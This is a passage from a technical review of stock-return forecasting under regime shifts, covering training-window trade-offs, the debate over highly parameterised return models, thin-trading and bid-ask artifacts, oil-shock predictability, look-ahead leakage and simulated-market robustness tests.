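The input x lies between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the slope changes by a small amount η each period. A linear model cannot reproduce the sine wave, whose size is γ. A flexible model, here a kernel regression that can fit smooth curves, can. With all constants set to one, the bounds for a window of k periods are

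linear model: γ² + 1/k + ηk

flexible model: 1/k^(2/3) + ηk

Let the drift η be 0.0001. The linear model's best window is then 1/√η, or 100 periods. For the flexible model, the scaling rule η^(−3/5) gives about 250 periods. (The exact minimum of the second formula is nearer 200, but the error there is almost the same.)

| Window (periods) | Linear model, γ = 0.1 | Linear model, γ = 0.2 | Flexible model |
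|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| 250 | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.141 | 0.110 |

When the missed nonlinearity is 0.1, the linear model's lowest error is 0.030, compared with 0.050 for the flexible model. When it is 0.2, the linear model's lowest error rises to 0.060, and the flexible model is more accurate. The two models perform equally well at about 0.17. With a window of 1,000 periods, both do badly because drift adds 0.1 to the error in every column.

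Faster drift favours the linear model. If the slope changes a hundred times as quickly, the best windows shrink to 10 periods for the linear model and about 16 for the flexible one, and the missed nonlinearity would have to exceed about 0.34 before the flexible model did better. The constants are arbitrary, so 100 and 250 do not represent numbers of days.

### A test on industry portfolios

Capponi and colleagues tested the idea on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016, with 129 predictors. They first compared a ridge regression trained on the last 64 months with a random forest trained on all available history. In each of the period's three recessions, the ridge regression had the higher R² in more than half of the industries. Their data begin in September 1987, so for 1990 both models trained on the same months. Only the difference in flexibility can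 explain that year's result.

They then built a procedure, ATOMS, that picks a model and a training window each month. The candidates are ridge regression, two other penalised linear regressions (LASSO and elastic net) and random forests, each trained on windows that range from one month to the whole history. ATOMS compares candidates in pairs by their squared errors on days held back from training, and chooses how far back each comparison goes. If one model was better over ten years but the other has been better recently, by more than chance would explain, ATOMS compares them only on the recent period. All but the last of the alternatives in the table choose among the same candidates using a fixed amount of history. The last is a linear model that switches between two estimated regimes. R² is measured against a forecast of zero.

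| R² by method of choosing the model | Jan 1990–Nov 2016 | Gulf War recession (Jun–Oct 1990) | 2001 recession (May–Oct) | Financial crisis (Nov 2007–Jun 2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| Last 32 months | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.6% | −0.1% |
| Last 128 months | 4.1% | −3.1% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| All history | 4.3% | −3.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Cross-validation on last 36 months | 3.5% | −0.9% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
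| Two-regime linear model | −2.6% | −44.1% | 8.1% | −0.8% |

ATOMS came first in every column, but by small margins in 2001 and 2008. The best of the three fixed histories was 32 months in the 1990 recession, 128 months in 2001 and the full record in the financial crisis, so a short memory does not always help in a crisis. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a long history may include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one more than the preceding calm does. The bound does not reflect this benefit because it counts only the most distant period in the window.

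The Gulf War result looks the most striking but is also the most fragile. Capponi and colleagues attribute it to the oil shock after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which had no precedent in their data. But the full history was then only 33 to 37 months long, so the 32-month window left out at most five months, all between September 1987 and January 1988, around the stock market crash of October 1987. The gap between 0.9% and −3.1% therefore depends on whether the selection used those few months, and the test itself lasted five months.

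The R² levels also call for caution, because some of the predictors are monthly values that the researchers assigned to every trading day of the month. Unless they lagged the values first, this would have leaked later information into earlier days. All the methods used the same predictors, so a leak would affect their ranking less than their R² levels. ATOMS also raised the monthly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the forecasts from 0.30 to 0.33 after trading costs, but Capponi and colleagues set those costs very low. They charged 0.04% divided by 252 for each unit of turnover, or about 0.002% a month for a monthly turnover of 12. Charging the full 0.04% per unit would have cost about 0.5% a month.

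None of the candidates was an LSTM or a transformer, so extending the findings to those models relies on the theory. Networks with many parameters have a larger estimation error and need longer windows to control it, so they take in more outdated data. The bound assumes that training finds the model with the lowest squared error in its class, but neural network training does so only approximately. Capponi and colleagues also did not calculate the complexity term for LSTMs or transformers.

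### Do larger models forecast better?

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) seem to contradict all this in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They argued that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. In their best-known experiment, they forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 variables, such as dividend yields and interest rates. They turned these into as many as 12,000 random features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the variables, and ran a regression on only the last 12 months. The strategy invested in proportion to the forecast. Its performance improved as the number of features grew, and an earlier version of the paper credited the gains largely to an ability to predict recessions.

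A regression can fit 12 returns perfectly with 12,000 coefficients in infinitely many ways. Without a penalty, the method picks the solution with the smallest coefficients, and adding features makes that solution steadier. For uncorrelated inputs and c = p/n above 1, Coqueret and Laguerre's formula becomes

excess error = noise variance/(c − 1) + squared changes in coefficients/c + (1 − 1/c) × predictable variance

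At c = 1.1, the first term is ten times the noise variance, which ruins the forecasts. At c = 1,000, it is only 0.1% of the noise variance, and the error from a concept shift has also shrunk by a factor of 1,000. But the last term shows that the model misses 99.9% of the predictable variance. A regime shift does little harm because the model has learned almost nothing that could become outdated. In this setting, it beats a forecast of zero only if the predictable part of returns varies more than the noise, and in the stock market it varies far less. The random features are strongly correlated, though, so the strategy's success could have come from those correlations.

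Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that when a regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window, with larger weights on months whose inputs resemble the current month's. Dividend yields and interest rates move slowly, so within a 12-month window the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. The forecast is therefore high after recent gains, and a strategy that trades on it is a form of momentum trading. When the inputs are volatile, all the past months resemble the current one less, so the weights shrink and the strategy invests less.

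A rule with no estimated parameters does nearly the same as the complex strategy. Nagel weighted the last 12 returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, and divided the sum by the recent variance of the inputs. The complex strategy's abnormal return, measured against the market, had a t-statistic of 2.4. When Nagel also controlled for the simple rule, the abnormal return fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic fell to 0.9.

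Nagel then changed the regime artificially by adding a component to market returns that made gains tend to follow losses. A model that learned from its data should have switched to betting on reversals, but the 12,000-feature regression kept its positive weights on recent returns and earned negative abnormal returns. In the actual data, almost all of its gains came before the 1970s.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found an even simpler equivalent. They added an intercept to the regression, and the forecasts came close to the average return of the last 12 months. Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise report a correlation of 97.5% between that average and the forecasts of a heavily penalised version. Guo and colleagues compared Sharpe ratios before and after 1975:

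| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Investing in proportion to the last 12 months' average return | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The complex model's return R² against the 12-month average stayed between −2% and 0%. Guo and colleagues also gave the model inputs from randomly chosen other dates, and about two thirds of these placebo runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original. Momentum in the market index worked in the first period but not in the second, and the 12,000 features neither captured it nor adjusted when it disappeared.

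The complex strategy's returns depend heavily on the period. Coqueret and Laguerre repeated it over 15-year spans and found an average return of 7% a month in 2005–2019 but 0.5% in 1975–1989. The 7% figure does not necessarily contradict Nagel's finding that the gains ended in the 1970s. It is a raw return, which grows with the size of the positions and includes the rise of the market itself, whereas Nagel measured performance after adjusting for the market.

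In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, proponents Kelly and Malamud argue that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the method shrinks them. Buncic had averaged the forecasts from many random draws of features before measuring performance, and the advantage of large models disappeared. Drawing on their distinction, Kelly and Malamud replied, in Nagel's account, that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. They also see the strategy as timing the market by the volatility of the inputs more than by momentum. But they acknowledge that financial markets probably change over time and that complex models still need to be made robust to breaks.

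Chen, Kelly and Malamud's later estimate that at least 20% of the variation in market returns is predictable supports a weaker claim, that a signal exists even though current models miss it. Their reasoning starts from the score that a model would get if it fitted pure noise. Suppose that score is an R² of −40%. If the model actually scores −10%, Chen and colleagues infer that some signal must have offset the damage:

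true R² ≥ (measured R² + gap)/(1 + gap) = (−0.10 + 0.40)/1.40 = 21%

The gap of 0.40 depends only on the inputs. The derivation assumes constant noise variance, so a change in volatility can look like a hidden signal. If the noise variance is twice as high in the test period, a model fitted to pure noise has an R² of −20% instead of −40%, and the formula gives a true R² of at least 14% although it is actually zero.

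Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, narrows the disagreement by asking how heavy a shrinkage penalty a large model needs. For random-feature regressions, the theory defines a frontier separating the combinations of signal strength and penalty that beat a zero forecast from those that lose to it. The weaker the signal, the heavier the penalty must be, and a concept shift raises the signal strength required. Researchers can therefore protect the model against a signal that weakens after training by choosing the penalty in advance, but not by adding features. If the signal weakens, the more features the model has, the further its error relative to a zero forecast departs from what the researchers expected.

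## Theory: how thin trading and outside shocks distort what a model learns

The theory of regime shifts assumes that recorded returns are correct and concerns how long they stay relevant. For a thinly traded stock, the returns themselves can be wrong because the recorded prices are often out of date. A network can correctly learn the patterns in such data, yet trading on them can still earn nothing. With outside shocks, the prices are usually accurate, but the inputs don't include the cause of the largest moves, and even a long history contains few such moves.

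### Out-of-date prices

Lo and MacKinlay (1989), in *An Econometric Analysis of Nonsynchronous Trading*, start from a true return that nobody observes directly:

true return = average return + exposure × market surprise + the stock's own news

Market surprises and company news are independent from one day to the next, so nothing in the past predicts them. Each day the stock fails to trade with probability p, in which case its recorded return is zero. When it next trades, its recorded return is the sum of the true returns since the last trade. Suppose the true returns from Monday to Thursday are 1%, −2%, −1% and 0.5%, and the stock does not trade on Tuesday or Wednesday. Ignoring compounding, the recorded returns are 1%, 0%, 0% and −2.5%.

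If a stock has a 30% chance of not trading on any given day, the missed trades create almost no false pattern in its own history. The return recorded when trading resumes is larger than usual, but earlier recorded returns don't help predict its direction. If the average return is zero, the autocorrelation (the correlation between one day's return and the next day's) is exactly zero. With an average daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 2%, it is about −0.0002.

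The result is very different for a portfolio of many such stocks, in which company news averages out. On any day, 70% of the stocks trade and reflect that day's market surprise. That 70% includes the 21% of all stocks (0.7 × 0.3) that did not trade the day before, and their returns also reflect the previous day's surprise. With an exposure of 1 and an average return of zero, this gives

recorded portfolio return = 0.7 × today's surprise + 0.21 × yesterday's + 0.063 × the day before's + ...

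The autocorrelation of this series is p raised to the lag in days, so it is 0.30 at one day, 0.09 at two days and 0.027 at three. A network that forecasts tomorrow's return as 0.3 times today's has an R² of 0.3², or 9%, although the true returns are unpredictable. An investor cannot profit from this forecast, because the predictable part comes from stocks whose last recorded price is no longer on offer.

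A single thinly traded stock also becomes predictable when the inputs include something that trades all the time. Lo and MacKinlay show that returns on a frequently traded stock forecast those on a thinly traded one, but not the reverse. With p at 30% and a market exposure of 1, a market surprise of 1% today adds an average of 0.21% to the thin stock's recorded return tomorrow. If the daily standard deviation is 1% for the market and 2% for the stock, the return R² is 1.1%. A network that also has volume data can identify the days without trades and add up the market's moves since the last one, which raises this illusory predictability to an R² of about 5%.

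Thin trading can also make a model that has learned nothing look better. The persistence forecast is exactly right whenever the stock does not trade, which here is 30% of days. If true returns are normally distributed, its average absolute error is 19% lower than for a stock that trades daily. Its average squared error is the same, because the larger catch-up moves exactly offset the zeros. A price forecast therefore looks better on a thinly traded stock when scored on absolute error or exact hits, while its price-level R² stays about the same. Sorting days into "rise" and "no rise" can mislead too, because a constant forecast of "no rise" is right on the 30% of days without trades and on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 65%.

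Measuring returns over longer periods reduces the problem. For weekly returns on the same portfolio, Lo and MacKinlay's formula gives an autocorrelation of about 0.08, and the false R² drops from 9% to 0.6%.

Out-of-date prices explain only a small part of the autocorrelation in US stock returns. Lo and MacKinlay sorted US stocks into twenty portfolios by company size for 1962 to 1987. Weekly returns on the portfolio of the smallest companies had an autocorrelation of 0.46. For missed trades to explain all of it, these stocks would have had to go untraded on 78% of days. They also counted how many stocks had gone untraded on the last trading day of each month. Those counts implied a weekly autocorrelation below 0.02 for an equal-weighted index, while the recorded figure was 0.30.

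Some of the rest may reflect prices that really do react slowly. Jong-Ho Park of Sunchon National University and co-authors compared returns over separate periods with a trade in between, so that no out-of-date price could link the two. They still found autocorrelation and attributed much of it to prices that adjust only partly to news at first. The same design would help to check a network's results on thinly traded stocks. Researchers would count a forecast only if the stock traded between the forecast and the start of the period over which they measure the return.

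The rule that autocorrelation equals p also requires a large portfolio. Chelley-Steeley and Steeley show in *Portfolio size, non-trading frequency and portfolio return autocorrelation* that very infrequent trading can lower the autocorrelation, and even make it negative, when the portfolio is too small for company news to average out. A network trained on an index of a dozen thinly traded stocks could therefore learn the opposite rule from one trained on an index of several hundred.

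### Bid–ask bounce

Trading costs also create a false pattern by making successive price changes negatively correlated, even in an efficient market, as Roll (1984) showed in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread*. Ødegaard (2023), in *Trading costs*, sets out the probabilities step by step.

Suppose a stock's fair value is 101 and does not move. A dealer buys at 100 and sells at 102, and the next order is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. After a trade at 102, the price can only stay there or fall to 100. After a trade at 100, it can only stay or rise. Two rises in a row, or two falls, are impossible:

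| | Next change −2 | Next change 0 | Next change +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This change −2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| This change 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| This change +2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

Only the two corner cells with a fall and a rise contribute to the covariance between successive changes:

covariance = 2 × 1/8 × (−2 × 2) = −1

In general it is −(spread²)/4, where the spread is the gap between the two quotes.

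A network can learn this easily. The best forecast is always 101, which misses by 1 every time, for an average squared error of 1. Persistence is exactly right half the time and misses by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. The network's R² on returns is therefore 50%, and it predicts the direction correctly whenever the price moves.

A trader can't profit from these forecasts. Suppose a trader sells the stock short after a trade at 102. The dealer pays only 100. The next trade may well take place at 100, as the network forecast, but the trader has to pay 102 to buy the stock back, for a loss of 2. A backtest that assumes trades at recorded prices would show a sale at 102 and a purchase at an average of 101, for a profit of about 1% per trade.

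In real data, changes in fair value weaken the pattern. If fair value moves with a daily standard deviation of 2 and the closing price is equally likely to be either quote, the covariance is still −1, but the variance of price changes rises from 2 to 6. The autocorrelation is therefore −0.17, and a forecast from the previous day's change has an R² of 2.8%, which is still very large for daily returns. For a large company with a spread of 0.02, the effect is too small to detect.

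The strength of the pattern can change over the years. Roll's formula turns the covariance into an estimate of trading costs:

spread = 2 × √(−covariance)

Ødegaard applied it to individual trades in Norsk Hydro, a large Norwegian company. The estimated spread was 0.26% in September 1997 and 0.02% on 3 December 2012. Because the covariance depends on the square of the spread, the reversals had become about 200 times weaker. A network trained on the 1997 trades would have kept forecasting reversals that had nearly disappeared. This would be a concept shift with no change in the company or the economy. However, the estimates cover only one month and one day, which is a small sample.

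Closing prices show the bounce less reliably. Norsk Hydro's covariance was positive in four of the six years that Ødegaard examined with daily data, so the formula had no solution for those years. For the shipping company Odfjell, the formula gave spreads of 1.4% to 1.8% in three of five years. Daily data tend to work better for less active stocks, because their closing prices come closer to recording every trade.

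### Price impact and filled gaps

A large order can move the price of a thinly traded stock without any news. *Illiquidity and stock returns* (Amihud, 2002) gives the usual explanation, which goes back to the economist Albert Kyle. Dealers cannot tell whether a buyer knows something or merely has cash to invest, so they raise the price when purchases exceed sales and lower it when sales exceed purchases.

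Suppose a fund has to sell $200,000 of a small manufacturer's shares, four times the normal daily volume. The price falls 5% and then recovers over the following week. A network may learn that falls on unusually high volume tend to reverse, and a small buyer can profit from this pattern, unlike the bid-ask bounce. But buying $200,000 of the shares after the fall might push the price up by as much as the fund had pushed it down. A backtest that assumes trades happen at recorded prices leaves out this effect, so it doesn't limit how much a buyer can trade at a profit.

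Data files often cover days without trades by repeating the last price, a practice called forward filling. This makes a day when nobody traded look the same as a day when the stock traded and its price did not change, although only the first implies that a catch-up may be due. Forward filling also distorts scaling. If a program divides returns by their standard deviation over the last ten days, and the stock did not trade on nine of them, an ordinary catch-up return can look extreme. If all the prices in the window are identical, the standard deviation is zero and the division fails.

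Adding the number of days since the last trade as an input removes the ambiguity, but it also helps the network forecast catch-up price moves that nobody can trade on. A safer approach is to calculate returns from the midpoint between the buying and selling quotes. Dealers can update their quotes without a trade, and the midpoint does not bounce between the two quotes as trade prices do. But historical quotes are much harder to obtain than closing prices, especially for small markets.

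### How researchers measure liquidity

Liquidity is the ease of trading a stock quickly without moving its price. The three usual measures capture different aspects of it:

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-return days | Share of days on which the closing price does not change | Counts days when the stock traded but closed unchanged |
| Amihud's ratio | Absolute daily return divided by the value traded that day, averaged over a year | Undefined on days without trades |
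| Bid–ask spread | Selling quote minus buying quote, as a percentage of the price | Needs quote data, and covers only small orders |

Bekaert, Harvey and Lundblad, in *Liquidity and Expected Returns*, used zero-return days because the measure needs only daily returns. It assumes that investors do not trade when new information is worth less than the cost of trading. In data up to 2003, the share of zero-return days was 6.6% in Taiwan, 43% in Pakistan and 52% in Colombia, and it averaged 31% across the emerging markets in the sample. If zero returns are a fair guide to missed trades, the 30% chance of no trade in the worked example is close to that average. The figures give large companies more weight, so a typical small company probably had more zero-return days.

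The count doesn't reflect how the days without trades are spread over the month. Bekaert and colleagues compare a stock that trades every other day with one that doesn't trade for the first half of the month and then trades daily. Both score 50%, but the second stock's price has a much larger catch-up move when trading resumes. They therefore built a second measure that gives long gaps more weight, using the market's return to estimate what the stock would have returned had it traded.

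Amihud's ratio measures price impact, or how far a stock's price moves per dollar traded. A stock that moves 2% on $100,000 of trading has a ratio 1,000 times that of a stock that moves 2% on $100 million. The ratio is crude, because a price may also move sharply on little trading when investors agree about the news. Amihud compared it across stocks with two finer estimates from 1984, one of price impact and one of fixed trading costs, which together accounted for 30% of its variation. In *Do liquidity measures measure liquidity*, Goyenko, Holden and Trzcinka (2009) tested many liquidity measures against detailed trading records and found that Amihud's captures price impact well, while newer measures were better for spreads.

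The choice of illiquidity measure matters when researchers ask whether networks forecast illiquid stocks better or worse than liquid ones. Sorting by zero-return days mainly separates stocks by how out of date their prices are, while sorting by spread mainly separates them by the size of the bid-ask bounce. Stale prices and bounce can both raise measured accuracy even as trading opportunities get worse.

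### Three ways an outside shock reaches a stock

For a stock exposed to a commodity such as oil, one can write

return = exposure × oil surprise + everything else

The oil surprise is the change in the oil price minus the change markets expected. An airline stock with an exposure of −0.4 falls 6% when the oil price unexpectedly jumps 15%, as in the earlier example of the pipeline attack.

A model of past prices cannot forecast the direction of the surprise unless someone with advance knowledge has already traded on it, because the surprise averages zero given everything the market knew beforehand. The size of the next move may be easier to predict, since large moves tend to cluster, but that is a forecast of volatility rather than direction.

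The relationship between inputs and returns may also change after the shock. Suppose the airline had contracts that fixed its fuel price for the year, so its exposure was only −0.1. When the contracts expire, the exposure becomes −0.4, but the share's price history does not include the expiry date. This is a regime shift, so the earlier trade-off between old and new data applies.

Finally, the price may adjust slowly. For example, the airline's stock might move by −0.4% for each 1% oil surprise on the same day, and by a further −0.04% the next day. If oil surprises have a daily standard deviation of 2.5% and the airline's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, yesterday's oil surprise forecasts today's return with an R² of (0.04 × 2.5)²/2², or 0.25%. A model with oil prices among its inputs could exploit this, but an oil surprise of one standard deviation moves the forecast by only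 0.1 percentage points, so the trade would be profitable only after very large surprises or with very low trading costs.

Thin trading can look like slow adjustment. If the airline's shares reacted to oil at once but failed to trade on 30% of days, yesterday's oil surprise would forecast today's recorded return with a coefficient of −0.4 × 0.21, or −0.084. The R² would be 1.1%, more than four times the R² from the real delay, but a trader could not profit from this predictability. A network that seems to profit from oil news therefore needs to be tested on stocks that trade throughout the day.

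### Why rare shocks are hard to learn from

Squared error gives a single shock great weight. One miss of 10% adds as much to the total as 100 misses of 1%, because 10² = 100.

This can erase a pattern that holds nearly all the time. Suppose a certain input, such as a 3% fall over the past week, occurs on 100 days in the training data. On 99 of them, the stock gains an average of 0.1% the next day. On the remaining day, a war breaks out and the stock falls 10%. The average outcome is

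(99 × 0.1% − 10%)/100 = −0.001%

A network trained on squared error will forecast almost no change. If the war had broken out a day later, after a different pattern, the same network would have forecast a gain of 0.1%.

If the model is trained on absolute errors instead, the shock counts as much as 10 ordinary misses rather than 100. The best forecast is then the median outcome, which a single extreme day barely affects. But an investor who buys after every such fall earns the average return, not the median, and that average is zero in this sample. The squared-error forecast is the right one if wars of this kind come once in 100 such days, but one event is too few to estimate how often they come.

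A large network may also fit the shock day separately, using whatever else was unusual in the input window before it. If trading volume was low because of a holiday, the network could learn to forecast a crash after quiet holidays. Penalties on large parameters make this less likely, but they also weaken any response to real warning signs.

A longer history helps less than the number of added returns suggests, because large outside shocks are rare. Gorodnichenko and Weber, in *Oil Supply and Demand Shocks*, cite the economist James Hamilton's 2011 observation that a sharp rise in the oil price preceded 10 of the 11 postwar recessions in the United States. That is about one episode every six or seven years. Twenty years of daily data contain some 5,000 returns but perhaps three such episodes, and a chronological split might put two in the training period and one in the test. The three may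 have little in common, since an embargo, an invasion and a boom in demand can all raise the oil price.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stocks keep falling on the day after an oil shock. If the true effect is −0.5% and returns at such times have a standard deviation of 4%, it takes 256 shocks to reach a t-statistic of 2:

0.5/(4/√256) = 2

Adding more stocks does not solve the problem. A panel of 1,000 companies supplies 1,000 returns on the day after a shock, but they all reflect the same shock and much of the same market movement. The panel can show which companies are more exposed than others, but not how the market as a whole usually reacts, because it contains only one observation of that reaction per shock. The same limit applies to tests of neural forecasts in actual crises.

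### What econometrics says about oil and stocks

How a change in the oil price affects stocks depends on its cause. In *The Impact of Oil Price Shocks on the U.S. Stock Market*, Kilian and Park (2009) separated changes in oil supply, global demand for industrial commodities, and demand specific to oil, such as stockpiling by buyers who fear a shortage. They used a vector autoregression, a set of linear equations relating each variable to recent values of all the variables, fitted to monthly data on oil production, world economic activity and the oil price.

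Kilian and Park found that higher oil prices lower stock returns, as is commonly believed, only when oil-specific demand shocks cause the increase. When a stronger world economy drove up the price of oil, US stocks also rose. Changes in oil supply mattered much less. In *How do international stock markets respond to oil demand and supply shocks?*, Güntner (2011) extended the method to six developed countries from 1974 to 2011 and found that unexpected supply shortfalls had no significant effect in any of them.

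A network whose only outside input is the oil price has trouble telling why oil rose. Suppose stocks gain 2% when a boom raises oil by 10%, and lose 2% when fear of a shortage raises it by the same amount. If both occur equally often in the training data, the average response to a 10% rise is zero, and the network learns to ignore oil. If booms dominate the training years, it learns to associate higher oil prices with stock gains, and wrongly forecasts gains in the next shortage. Adding a measure of world economic activity might separate the two cases, but such data appear with a delay.

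The responses also seem to vary over time. In *Time-Varying Effect of Oil Market Shocks on the Stock Market*, Kang, Ratti and Yoon (2015) allowed both the coefficients and the size of the shocks to vary, and found evidence that both changed over time. A model that correctly identifies why oil prices moved may therefore still apply an outdated coefficient.

Kilian and Park attribute 22% of the long-run variation in US stock returns to oil supply and demand shocks combined. This figure measures how much of the variation in past returns the shocks explain once they are known, not how accurately a model could forecast returns. Most of the 22% belongs to the first of the three cases above.

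Evidence for slow adjustment comes from Driesprong, Jacobsen and Maat (2003), in *Striking Oil*. They regressed each month's stock market return on the previous month's change in the oil price, using data from October 1973 to April 2003:

return this month = constant + coefficient × oil price change last month + error

The coefficient was negative in all 18 developed markets and statistically significant in 12. For the United States it was −0.086, so a 10% fall in the oil price was associated with an extra return of about 0.9 percentage points the following month, roughly doubling the average. In the emerging markets, which had shorter histories, 8 of 30 coefficients were significant. A strategy that switched between stocks and short-term bills earned about 4% a year more than its risk would justify, after small trading costs. The researchers acknowledged that this was not a true out-of-sample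 result, because they already knew the pattern had continued in the test period.

The size of the US effect is a reason to doubt it. The coefficient and the volatility of the two series imply a monthly R² of about 4%. By Campbell and Thompson's measure, an investor who could rely on that would more than quadruple their average return. The oil effect was also significant in only five of the developed markets when the regressions included the return on the world market, so the results from different countries are not independent confirmation.

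In the published version of *Striking oil* (2008), Driesprong, Jacobsen and Maat concluded that investors underreact to oil news. Oil price changes predicted stock returns more strongly when they left a gap of several trading days between the two, as one would expect if investors need time to work out what an oil move means. *Predicting Asset Returns with Expected Oil Price Changes* supports this reading. It reports that the forecastable part of oil price movements predicts returns in several industries unrelated to oil, such as household goods and construction, but not the returns of oil companies, whose investors presumably follow the oil price closely.

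Later tests weakened the case. Fan and Jahan-Parvar (2009), in *US Industry-Level Returns and Oil Prices*, found an effect in about a fifth of US industries when they used spot prices (for immediate delivery), but only weak evidence with futures prices. *Oil Price Shocks and Stock Return Predictability* traces the effect to oil price changes caused by outside events, mostly wars in the Middle East and breakdowns of the OPEC cartel. If so, only a handful of the 355 months in the original sample are informative, and the t-statistics overstate how much anyone can learn from the sample.

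The broadest retest, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, uses data to 2020. For US stocks, the oil variable had a t-statistic of −1.47 and an R² of 0.29% even within the sample, compared with −3.57 and about 4% in the original data. Its coefficient in the second half of the sample was less than half that in the first. The out-of-sample R² was −0.12%. The published version, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024), uses data to 2021. It reports that oil was not unusual, as more than a third of the 29 newer predictors were no longer significant even within the sample.

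The original oil effect may have been partly luck, or investors may have traded it away after reading about it, as McLean and Pontiff found for other patterns. The retest cannot separate these explanations. It also covers only the US market at a monthly horizon, so it doesn't rule out delayed reactions to oil prices that last a few days or occur only in particular industries. But there is little reason to expect that adding last month's oil price to a network will improve its forecasts of the US index.

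### Why same-day oil prices leak the future

Some models appear to use oil far more successfully because their inputs include the oil price from the day they are forecasting. In the airline example, the same day's oil surprise accounts for (0.4 × 2.5)²/2², or 25%, of the variance of the airline's returns. The previous day's surprise accounts for 0.25%, so shifting the oil column by one row in the data file multiplies the R² by 100.

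A forecast of an airline's share price for Tuesday, made on Monday evening, cannot use Tuesday's change in the oil price. By the time that change is known, the share price already reflects most of it. It is easy to give a model this information by mistake, because a table with one row per date puts Tuesday's oil price next to Tuesday's share price, and a program that predicts one column from the others will use the oil price to predict the share price.

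A regression on same-day oil prices is sound for purposes other than forecasting. It estimates the airline's exposure to oil, which an investor needs for hedging. It can also estimate how far the shares would fall if oil rose by 15%, but forecasting the shares this way would require forecasting oil first. Driesprong and colleagues also added the same month's oil change to their regression, but only to check that last month's change still mattered with it included.

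Lagging by calendar date is not always enough, because markets close at different times. Shares in Oslo stop trading in the afternoon, while oil futures in New York trade for several more hours. If news in those hours moves oil, Oslo shares cannot respond until the next morning. Suppose a model uses Tuesday's New York price to forecast the Oslo return from Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close. Strictly, there is no leak, since the oil price is known before Oslo opens. But the return includes the opening jump, and nobody can buy at Tuesday's closing price after the news. Measuring the return from Wednesday's opening trade removes the jump.

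Some public oil price series use monthly averages, which are not known until the month ends. Averaging can also create false correlations between one month's price change and the next, so Driesprong and colleagues used end-of-month prices instead.

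## Controlled experiments with simulated shifts and adaptive models

Real markets have few large shocks, and the exact effects of those shocks are unknown. In a simulation, researchers can produce thousands of shocks and know when each began and what it changed. They can also generate as much post-shock data as they like and train a second model on it to check whether the original model is out of date.

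The experimenter also chooses the kind of change. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of data streams in general, simulates an abrupt switch from one rule to another, a gradual blend of the two over 1,000 steps, and a recurring shift that alternates between them every 1,000 steps. A model that discards the old rule adapts well to the abrupt switch but has to relearn that rule each time a recurring shift brings it back. A good result therefore applies only to the kinds of change tested.

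### Shocks in a simulated market

*DSLOB* (Cao, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers used ABIDES, a program that simulates an exchange where artificial traders place orders. Some traders act at random, some follow recent price trends, and market makers post quotes on both sides. Value traders receive noisy estimates of what the stock is worth, and buy when they expect its price to rise. At a random moment, the researchers add a shock to the value that these traders observe, equally likely to be positive or negative. Value traders then arrive much more often for a while.

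Three networks were trained on simulated data without shocks: DeepLOB, which is designed for order books (the lists of waiting buy and sell orders); a transformer; and AdaRNN, a recurrent network designed for data that change over time. Each used the last 100 snapshots of the order book to forecast the midpoint between the best buy and sell quotes.

| Root mean squared error | Before the shock | After a small shock | After a large shock |
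|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLOB | 0.66 | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| Transformer | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| AdaRNN | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

DeepLOB was the most accurate network before the shock and by far the least accurate after a large one, when its error was 3.4 times as high. AdaRNN's error stayed steady, which Cao and colleagues treat as a sign of robustness, but AdaRNN may have learned too little for a shock to make it worse. It was the least accurate network before the shock, and its error was near 1, which is what a constant forecast would score if the researchers had scaled the prices in each period to a standard deviation of 1. They do not give the scale.

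Cao and colleagues did not include a persistence forecast, which would have followed the price to its new level. They also did not train a network on data from after the shock, although the simulator makes this easy, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effects of an outdated model from those of a harder period. They describe the change as a covariate shift, but a rush of value traders probably changes how the price responds to a given order book, which would make it a concept shift as well.

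### Adapting to recent inputs

Test-time adaptation tries to repair a trained model during use, from recent inputs alone. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, tested it on a small convolutional network, which slides short filters along the window of past days. Like many networks, it contains normalisation layers that rescale an intermediate value u:

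output = γ × (u − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of u in the training data, and γ and β are parameters that the network learned. The frozen version keeps all four fixed. A second version recomputes μ and σ from recent data. A third changes γ and β through gradient updates, which are small steps that reduce a loss.

Either kind of adaptation can cancel a change in the mean and spread of u. Suppose u had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and now has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Refreshing the statistics subtracts 0.5 from u and divides the result by 2. Halving γ and lowering β by a quarter of the old γ has the same effect.

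For forecasts of direction, the daily procedure with gradient updates runs as follows:

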